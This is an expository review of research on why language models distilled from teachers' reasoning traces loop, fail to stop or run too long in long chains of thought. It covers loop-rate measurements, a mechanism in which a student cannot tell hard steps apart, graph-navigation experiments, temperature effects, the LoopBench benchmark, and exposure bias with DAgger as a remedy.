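# Why supervised fine-tuning alone leaves language models unstable in very long chains of reasoning, and whether on-policy reinforcement learning addresses it

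## How models learn to reason at length, and what counts as unstable

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of words on a hard mathematics problem. Developers build such models in two main ways. In imitation, they train a weaker model to reproduce traces collected from a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself and the training favours attempts that succeed. Models trained only by imitation often go wrong in very long traces. They repeat one sentence endlessly, keep restarting the same argument, or wander until they reach the length limit. Many developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning, partly in the hope that it will prevent these failures.

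### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question $x$ and the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ written so far, together called the context, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the most likely token is always picked, and at higher temperatures less likely ones are sometimes picked.

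The model cannot erase anything it has written, so a wrong step at token 3,000 is still in the context at token 30,000. It stops by producing a special end marker, which it predicts like any other token. If it never produces one, the software cuts the output off at a token limit.

Such long outputs are useful partly because of the design of the transformer, the network behind most current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do only a fixed number of computations one after another, however long the question. Writing a token and reading it back in gives the model another pass. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits the number of serial computations when the model writes no steps, but with $T$ written steps the number can rise to $T$. *The Expressive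 Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds substantial power on sequential problems.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task that needs many steps in a row, multiplying a long list of elements of a finite group. Small transformers that wrote down the running product after each element solved the task at every length tried. When the researchers erased these running products before asking for the answer, accuracy fell to chance. They then erased the reasoning traces of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students). Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage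 points. Shuffling the tokens of a trace lowered accuracy as much as deleting the trace, although shuffling its sentences did not lower it.

These results concern what length makes possible, but a model that repeats one sentence a thousand times also gets the extra passes and makes no progress. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a long chain of thought as one that not only uses many tokens but also tries several paths, goes back when one fails, and finds and corrects its own errors.

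### Learning from a teacher's traces

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of each next token in given example texts. When the examples come from a stronger model, the practice is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. For a question $x$ and a teacher's trace $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$, training minimizes

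$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{1:t-1}\right).$$

The loss is small when the student gives high probability to every token the teacher wrote. At every step, the student predicts the next token from the *teacher's* preceding text, which appears to the right of the bar in the formula. The loss therefore does not depend on what the student would have written itself.

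*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the best documented open version of the procedure, based on more than 1,000 controlled experiments on its separate steps. The researchers gathered questions from forums, contests and other models, and found that using one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. They filtered the questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response, removed duplicates, and had the teacher model answer each question several times, which enlarged the dataset at least sixteenfold. They chose QwQ-32B as the teacher. Training on its answers gave better results than training on DeepSeek-R1's, although QwQ-32B scores lower on the target benchmarks. Training a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters on the final 1.2 million examples produced OpenThinker3-7B, which solved 53% of the 2025 AIME.

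Filtering reasoning traces for correctness turned out to matter less than people had assumed. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe the usual practice of checking each trace against the known answer, discarding the wrong ones, and often having another model tidy up the rest. Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of filtering answers, and none brought a significant gain. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, did not filter for correctness at all. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 olympiad proofs from a 685-billion-parameter teacher, keeping flawed proofs as long as the reasoning section closed properly and an explicit proof followed.

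Developers do remove malformed text from the training data. The recipe in *Iris* (2026) for a model that searches the web removes traces with repetition loops, runaway tool calls or reasoning that never terminates. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes a lighter filter that also drops examples with excessive repetition. Yet after plain SFT, the family's 3-billion-parameter model was verbose and repetitive, with what the report calls "infinite generations". A light filter will let some bad examples through, but it is hard to believe that those few taught the model to behave this way so often. The cause is probably something other than loops copied from the data.

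Small models learn to reason from a teacher's traces partly because reinforcement learning can't improve a model until it sometimes succeeds, whereas a trace provides information about a solution from the first example, as Cetin and colleagues explain. Distillation also takes less compute. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes distillation from long traces as the main approach for small models, but cites earlier findings that training on even a little long data can sharply degrade small students.

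### Learning from one's own attempts

Outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL) starts from questions with checkable answers and no reasoning traces. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had their model write 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each question. A simple program checked the final answer and the layout, but not the steps in between. The training then compared the attempts at each question, made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely, and moved on to new questions with the slightly changed model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response grew longer throughout, although there was no reward for length. The training cap, or maximum rollout length, was 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers raised it.

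The two methods differ in where their training text comes from. Training is on-policy if the text comes from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. A problem from the 2025 AIME shows the effect of this difference. How many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22? The last digit must be even, and the sum of the digits in odd positions must differ from the sum of those in even positions by a multiple of 11. Because the eight digits add up to 36, both sums must be 18. Counting the arrangements that meet these conditions gives 2,304.

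*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters working on this problem. The model handled the even digit correctly, made a mistake with the rule for 11, and reached a contradiction. It then restarted the analysis several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time.

Off-policy training on this problem would raise the student's probability of producing each token in a teacher's trace that applies the rule for 11 correctly. The student would practice continuing a sound argument, but not continuing from its own contradiction, unless the teacher happened to make the same mistake and recover.

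In on-policy training, the student would write its own attempts. Suppose that 13 of 16 attempts get stuck in the cycle and hit the token limit, while three escape and reach 2,304. The update makes the whole text of those three more likely, including whatever the student wrote to escape, and makes the other 13 less likely. If all 16 fail, they get the same score, and the student learns nothing from that problem.

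The line between on-policy and off-policy training is a little blurred in practice. Qu and colleagues let the model that generates the rollouts lag up to five updates behind the one being trained, to keep their machines busy. On-policy training also doesn't have to be RL. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model gives feedback on each token of text that the student wrote.

### From 2024 to 2026

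Long reasoning training became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model o1. With a single attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more RL and with more time spent thinking per question, a gain now known as test-time scaling. OpenAI kept the raw traces hidden. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its traces visible, along with smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples without RL. Many open distillation projects followed.

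*Marco-o1 v2* (March 2025) soon described distilled models that repeated themselves and reflected for so long that they never gave a final answer. By 2026 developers commonly used SFT and RL in sequence. Mistral, for example, trained its small reasoning models with SFT, then RL, then a stage of preference tuning. Outputs also kept getting longer. The 4-billion-parameter prover of Qu and colleagues averages about 94,000 tokens on a single olympiad proof, and about two million when a surrounding program combines many attempts.

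### Four measures of instability

"Unstable" can mean several things in this literature, and at least four of them are measurable.

The most direct measure of instability is the share of outputs that loop. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, and its teacher QwQ-32B looped in 4%. Because this definition counts only exact repeats, it will miss a model repeating the same reasoning if the wording varies enough. On one AIME problem, for example, OpenThinker3-1.5B derived the same trivial fact over and over before it started repeating a fixed sentence.

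Truncation is easier to count but harder to interpret. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3.5-4B, an open reasoning model, hit the token limit on AIME problems and how often it answered correctly. The accuracies are averaged over 16 attempts per problem, so the two rows do not match exactly.

| Token limit | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
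| Outputs cut off | 95% | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |

This model mostly needed more than 8,000 tokens to finish, so a test at that limit alone would make it look broken. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it still hit the limit in 45% of cases at 64,000 tokens. A truncation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the limit and the task, and it doesn't show whether the model was looping or doing slow but useful work.

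Growth in length means that a model's outputs are longer than the examples it learned from. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sequences of at most 45,000 tokens, but it often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was wrong. They call this length explosion.

The last measure is accuracy as the token budget grows. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it as a curve $G(B)$ in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, where $G(B)$ is the expected score when the model may spend a budget $B$, and point out that the curve need not rise. The bottom row of the table gives four points of such a curve. A flat curve is a failure that is harder to notice than a loop, since every output may look orderly and finish on time even though extra tokens don't improve accuracy.

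A single stability score would hide cases where one of these measures improves while another worsens. The fine-tuning that caused the length explosion in *QED-Nano* also raised the model's grade on a benchmark of olympiad proofs from 20.4% to 39.5%. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature removes most of the loops in the OpenThinker3 students, but the students still write much longer responses than their teacher. RL can also produce a trade-off. After Zavidnyi and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 8,000 tokens, the model's answers became far shorter and its accuracy at that limit rose from 9.2% to 50.4%. But at limits of 16,000 tokens and above, its accuracy stayed at 56.5%, well below what the original model reached at 64,000.

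The two questions are what in imitation causes the loops, the unfinished answers and the excess length, and which part of RL, if any, removes them. Comparing one model before and after RL is not enough to answer the second question, because RL changes several things at once: the model trains on its own text, the reward is based on the whole attempt, failed attempts become less likely, and a length cap penalizes attempts that do not finish in time.

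## How often distilled models loop, and why imitation produces loops

Pipis and colleagues made the fullest count of loops in distilled models. They gave nine open reasoning models all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. At temperature 0, every model looped on some problems, though at very different rates.

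| Model | Training in long reasoning | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | imitation of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | imitation of QwQ-32B | 10% |
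| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | imitation of o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | the same, then a little reinforcement learning | 45% |

Among the Qwen and OpenThinker3 students, smaller models loop more than larger ones with the same teacher. Both OpenThinker3 students also loop more than their teacher, QwQ-32B, and Pipis and colleagues base their main argument on this gap. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops about seven times as often, so it must have learned some of those probabilities wrongly.

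Models generally loop more on hard problems. For each model, the hard problems were the five it solved least often at temperature 0.8 in each of four 15-problem contests, and the easy problems were the five it solved most often. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept announcing it, with sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text," so some loops have little to do with the mathematics.

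A looser definition of looping would make the difference between student and teacher less clear. When the researchers counted any 10-token sequence that appeared 10 times, instead of a 30-token sequence that appeared 20 times, the looping rate rose to 84% for OpenThinker3-1.5B and 49% for QwQ-32B. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed many times.

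### A hard step next to an easy one

At many points in a reasoning trace, the teacher model might either take the next step of the argument or do something easier, such as restating a fact or starting over. Pipis and colleagues worked out what a student model learns if it can imitate the easy action but cannot tell which next step is correct.

Suppose there are $n$ kinds of context, all equally common. In contexts of kind $i$, the teacher takes the real step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. The student cannot tell the kinds of context apart, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Its average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

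$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i .$$

A loss of this form is smallest when each probability equals the action's frequency in the training data. The easy action makes up a share $p$ of the data and each real step makes up $(1-p)/n$, so the optimal student has $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$.

If $p = 0.3$, the teacher gives progress a probability of 0.7 and the easy action 0.3 in every context. A student that can't tell two real steps apart splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each 0.35, which is still more than 0.3. With three steps, each gets only about 0.23, so the easy action becomes the most likely choice. At temperature zero, the student then restates the fact, and does so again if it can't distinguish the new context from the old one.

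In general, the easy action becomes the student's most likely choice once $n$ is larger than $(1-p)/p$. If the teacher restates or restarts only one time in ten, the student has to confuse at least ten real steps with one another before it gets stuck. This could explain why many ordinary chat models loop less than the reasoning models built from them, since the chat models' training text contains less backtracking and restating.

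The optimization in this example worked, because the student reached the lowest loss possible with the information available to it. It still gives 70% of its probability to real steps, but that probability is split $n$ ways. The error is also present on the teacher's text, before the student has generated anything. So this mechanism doesn't require the student to encounter unfamiliar contexts, although that may well happen too.

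This result applies only loosely to real language models, where an "action" is a passage of many tokens and the model picks one token at a time. If all $n$ candidate steps begin with the same word, that word gets their combined 70%, and the model at least starts on one of them. The exact threshold of three is specific to the simplified setting.

Pipis and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind looping in a real trace. One AIME problem sorts twelve letters into six two-letter words, lists the words alphabetically, and asks for the probability that the last one contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its trace just before the final loop and had both the student model and its teacher continue from there. At temperature zero, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did.

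They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful insight, for example that no word may consist of two letters from H to L. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single point in a single trace, and nobody has measured $n$ or $p$ for a real reasoning step.

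### Loops in a task with known probabilities

To study the mechanism in a setting where every probability is known, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to navigate star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a central node, five paths lead outwards from there, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a list of all the connections, with randomly shuffled labels, and writes out a walk node by node. In the training walks, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

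The only hard choice is at the central node. Every other node has one way forward, and jumping back requires only copying the start node's label. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already shown in 2024 that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn which path to take in such graphs. A student that cannot distinguish the five paths should assign each a probability of 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

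The trained model, with about 85 million parameters, behaved much like this at temperature zero. It went back and forth between the start and the central node and reached the goal in only 5.5% of graphs, while picking a path at random and following it to the end would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, the model learned the right choice at the center, reached the goal almost every time, and did not loop.

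They also varied the size of the model on the short paths. The full 12-layer model never went back from the center to the start at temperature zero, while a two-layer model went back about 10 times per walk and a one-layer model about 53 times. These models differed only in their number of layers, so here at least size alone determined the looping. On the longer paths, even the 12-layer model did not learn the solution in training, although it has the capacity to represent it, so size was not the obstacle there. The researchers retrained the models after a reader noticed an error in the handling of padding, and these figures come from the corrected experiments. The correction changed some details but not the main conclusions.

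### Making the same mistake again

In the AIME problem about divisibility by 22, the student instead moved forward, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a second kind of walk, in which no step is hard to learn. The walk follows one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end. If that is not the goal, the walk returns to the start and repeats the random choice.

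A perfect student would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. The path it ranked highest at the center was the same on two consecutive visits 80% of the time. At temperature zero, it therefore kept going down the same path. It took its most frequent path about 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of graphs.

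Part of the model's bias toward its earlier choice must come from what it learned about the graph it was working on, and not only from copying that choice from the context. Its second-ranked choice also stayed the same in 60% of cases, even though the model never acted on that choice at temperature zero and so had no earlier instance to copy.

The researchers removed these loops with a small change to the training walks. They subtracted 0.1 from the probability of each path already visited and divided it among the other paths. At temperature zero, the model trained on these walks never took the same path twice and always reached the goal. Traces in which a teacher tries something new after each failure might prevent loops in the same way, though the experiment shows this effect only on the graphs.

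The two mechanisms can also combine. In another experiment, with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the student cannot recognize the correct path but can recognize a wrong one it has just tried. The best it can learn is to give that path its true probability, 0.125, and divide the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, about 0.097 each. The path that has just failed is then the most likely choice. At temperature zero, the model trained on these walks took the path it chose most often 17 times on average.

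The divisibility problem probably belongs with this combined case. When continuations were sampled from the point of the contradiction at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that all 50 of the teacher's corrected the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's. A slight bias between equally good options would produce a much smaller gap.

### Why a loop becomes harder to leave

Both mechanisms explain how a loop starts. Once it has started, the model assigns increasing probability to continuing it. In the two AIME traces that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

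Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this rise in eleven models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They repeated a sentence up to 200 times in the context and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model repeats the whole sentence again. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the chance of one more copy is 82%, and the chance of ten more is 13%. If each has a probability of 0.9999, the chance of a hundred more copies is 82%.

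Many sampling procedures make this worse. A common one, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9, and discards the rest. If the next token of the loop alone has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only candidate left, and the model cannot leave the loop at that point. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions for half of the sentences to become locked, meaning that this was true at every token. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 88% of the repeated passages were still locked at the end of the test.

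Researchers disagree about what causes this tendency. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two older families of explanation. The first is that models learn to repeat from repetition in their training text. The best evidence for this is a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text and found that more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. The second is that circuits in the trained network cause repetition by copying earlier text.

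Pipis and colleagues found that very little repetitive text in the training data is enough to make looping much worse. They replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only went back and forth between the start and the center. Early in a walk the model behaved as before, but after a few returns its probability of returning again rose towards 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns per walk rose from 6 to 34. The few looping examples that a data filter misses may therefore do real harm. However, they seem to do so only if the model already tends to loop. Making 1% of the training walks loop had only a small effect on the model with slightly uneven path choices, and none on the model that had learned to avoid paths already visited.

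A stronger model doesn't necessarily escape either. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model the beginnings of loops that its student had written, and at temperature zero the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. One trace from Pipis and colleagues suggests that a correction has to come early. At the first contradiction in the divisibility problem, the teacher, QwQ-32B, corrected the student's mistake immediately. Much later, when the student was repeating a short list of sums, all five of the teacher's continuations at temperature zero got stuck in the same loop.

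### What a higher temperature does

Most developers recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops, so most users will see lower loop rates than those at temperature zero. But a higher temperature does not teach the student model what it failed to learn.

Temperature $\tau$ changes each probability $q$ to a value proportional to $q^{1/\tau}$. The table shows the results for the student that gives 0.3 to jumping back and 0.14 to each of five paths, and for its teacher, which gives 0.7 to the correct path.

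| Temperature | Student jumps back | Student takes the correct path | Teacher takes the correct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

Raising the temperature gets the student out of the loop, but no temperature can make the correct path more likely than the four wrong ones, so the student has to find it by trial and error. In a version of the graph task where the training walks sometimes explore wrong paths, the trained student needed 67 tokens on average at temperature 1, while a perfect student would need 25. It reached the goal within the token limit in only 72% of graphs, whereas the teacher almost always did.

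The outcome was different when the student had learned nearly the right probabilities, as in the task with five equally good paths. Sampling at temperature 1 brought its average length to 29.6 tokens, almost the same as the teacher's 29.9, and raised its accuracy to about 99%. Excess length that remains at high temperature is thus a rough sign of how much the student failed to learn, so the long outputs of the OpenThinker3 students at high temperatures suggest larger learning errors.

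Chen and Wang point out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, discards unlikely tokens before applying the temperature. A higher temperature then cannot break a locked loop, because only one token is left to choose from.

Random sampling also removes repeated text more readily than repeated reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports the share of failed attempts at the 2025 AIME in which the model repeatedly returned to a line of reasoning it had already ruled out. The share was 83% at temperature zero and 48% with nucleus sampling for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 52% and 38% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These figures cover only failed attempts, so they are not comparable with the rates of Pipis and colleagues, but they are a good reason not to treat loops as a quirk of temperature zero.

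### Small students and long traces

The length of the teacher's traces also seems to affect how often distilled models loop. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the s1 models, Qwen models of different sizes that other researchers had fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. One version learned from fairly short traces by Google's Gemini, the other from much longer ones by DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues tested them on MATH-500 and used GPT-4o-mini to identify wrong answers that repeated the same content well over ten times.

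Smaller models repeated themselves more, and training on long traces made the repetition worse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the long DeepSeek traces, over 60% of the wrong answers were repetitive. One contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times. When the model did get out of a loop, it often fell back into it.

These percentages exclude correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the short traces solved 43% of the problems. If the long-trace version did about as well, roughly a third of all its answers were repetitive. The two versions also learned from different teachers, so the longer traces may not fully explain the difference in repetition.

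Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does a poor job of teaching a model when to stop. The end marker appears once among the thousands of tokens in a trace, and the loss gives it no more weight than any other token. They did not test this explanation separately, but they found that at the end of repeated passages in looping answers, the end marker was among the five most likely next tokens in 87.5% of cases.

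They then raised the score of the end marker slightly, without further training. The average answer of the 7-billion-parameter s1 model shrank from 4,843 to 1,984 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 77%. More than half of its original output was unnecessary, so on problems like these the excess length is largely a failure to stop. The adjustment could not help a model that has not yet found the solution.

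### Reasoning in circles before repeating text

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. The problems are of seven types. Three require long calculations, such as hundreds of decimals of a root or a quotient. The other four require long chains of logic, such as the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, or a circle of 30 people who each make a claim about which of their neighbors are lying.

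The researchers distinguish numerical loops, where a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, where one or more sentences repeat. The table gives some of their results, with the open models run at temperature 0.6 and Claude at its default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
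| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 25% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4% | 0.3% |

The numerical loops are hard to interpret. Ordinary chat models produce them about as often as reasoning models do, so training on long traces can't be the main cause. Some may not be failures. One sample problem asks for 700 decimals of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would exceed the 500-token threshold by answering correctly.

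The statement loops are more informative, because chat models rarely produce them and distilled models often do. They also occur at the moderate temperature of 0.6, even though all the open models were run with a penalty on repeated tokens. The rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 61% at temperature 0.1, 45% at 0.6 and 4% at 1.0. However, these rates come from problems that are unusually likely to cause loops. On the 2025 AIME, the same model at temperature 0.6 produced statement loops in only two of 30 responses.

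Duan and colleagues followed the model's internal state from sentence to sentence in several statement loops. They sorted the sentences of each trace into 200 groups by the activity they produced in the network's last layer. Some time before the text began to repeat, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups, repeating earlier content in new wording. Sentences from this phase typically begin with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe" and introduce another attempt or doubt. In the letter problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B also repeated content in new wording before it repeated the text itself.

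The researchers used the finding to build a detector that monitors the model's internal state for signs of circling. Across eight models, it triggered before the text repeated in 64 to 76% of looping traces, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also triggered in 24 to 34% of traces that never looped. In some of these false alarms, the model may have circled for a while and then stopped. If so, circling is common, and an endless loop is its worst outcome.

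### Imitation, size and reinforcement learning

QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3-1.5B, is about twenty times larger than its student and learned by reinforcement learning. Either difference could account for the gap in looping, so comparing the two models does not show that imitation causes it.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B allow a fairer comparison because both have about 32 billion parameters, but only the distilled model learned long reasoning solely by imitation. Pipis and colleagues found that the distilled model looped in 37% of responses at temperature zero, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. On LoopBench, its rate of statement loops was 36%, compared with 6% for QwQ-32B. These differences point to the training method as the cause, although the models come from different companies and surely differ in other ways.

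Models that only imitate show equally large differences. OpenThinker3-7B looped in 10% of its responses, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has nearly the same number of parameters, looped in 49%. On LoopBench, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student of a later version of DeepSeek-R1, had fewer statement loops than Qwen3-8B. A student's loop rate evidently depends heavily on what it imitates and which model it started from.

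Duan and colleagues conclude that looping has no clear connection with model size or distillation. The lack of a clear connection with size seems to come from combining the two kinds of loops. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, statement loops fall from 10% to 5% and 4%, while numerical loops rise from 19% to 22% and 26%. Statement loops also become rarer with size among the R1-distilled Qwen models. For statement loops alone, the LoopBench results agree reasonably well with those of Pipis and colleagues.

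Models can still loop after reinforcement learning. The two Phi-4 models differ only in a short additional phase of it, and their loop rates at temperature zero are practically the same, 43% before and 45% after. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-8B model looped in 57% of its 2025 AIME responses before reinforcement learning, 48% after one kind, and 27% after another. That paper used a much looser definition, under which more than 20 self-correction phrases counted as a loop. The character of the loops also changed with the first method, as the average number of self-correction phrases per response rose from 1 to 25.

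Closed models also loop, but they seldom repeat statements. Duan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Qwen-Plus in thinking mode, and found numerical loops in 4 to 15% of LoopBench responses but statement loops in about 1% or fewer. The developers have not published enough about the models' training to explain why.

Pipis and colleagues expect their first mechanism to affect reinforcement learning too. Roughly, a model that reinforces the best of $k$ attempts is imitating a better version of itself and may be unable to learn some of the steps that made those attempts succeed.

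The mechanism also implies that removing the loops is easier than fixing their cause. Suppose training halved the 0.3 probability that the student gives to jumping back, and split the difference equally among the five paths, which started at 0.14 each. Each path would then have 0.17 and jumping back 0.15, so at temperature zero the student would no longer loop. But it would still choose the wrong path four times out of five, because the training would not have made the right path any more likely than the others.

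## How small errors accumulate when a model continues its own text

In the graph experiments, the student's probabilities were wrong even on text like its teacher's. A further problem can arise when the student continues its own text, because its mistakes can produce contexts that did not appear in its training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Exposure bias should matter most in long outputs. An error may lead to an unfamiliar context, where another error is more likely, and this can repeat more times in a longer output.

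### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for programs that learn a task, such as steering a car in a racing game, by copying an expert. The expert stays near the middle of the road, so a program that drifts to the edge has been trained on hardly any examples of what to do there.

Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $e$ of the situations the expert encounters, and that the task lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the learner somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most about $e$, and it then spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

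$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2} \le eT^2 .$$

If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes would be $eT$. Doubling the length of a task would then double that number, whereas in the worst case it quadruples it.

Errors can grow this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 500 steps, the formula for this example gives about 12 mistakes, compared with 0.05 if each error caused no others.

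In a language model, the situation is the context and the action is the next token. The analogy with robots is limited, though, because tokens are discrete. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the $eT^2$ bound.

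### Corrections on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. For each situation the learner reaches, the expert provides the action it would have taken. The learner then trains on the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far, and the cycle repeats. In the racing game, the training data would soon include examples of steering from the edge of the road back to the middle.

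Now let $e$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues proved that the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to the length. With 500 steps, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and $u = 5$, the bound is 0.25, compared with 25 for the worst case of plain imitation.

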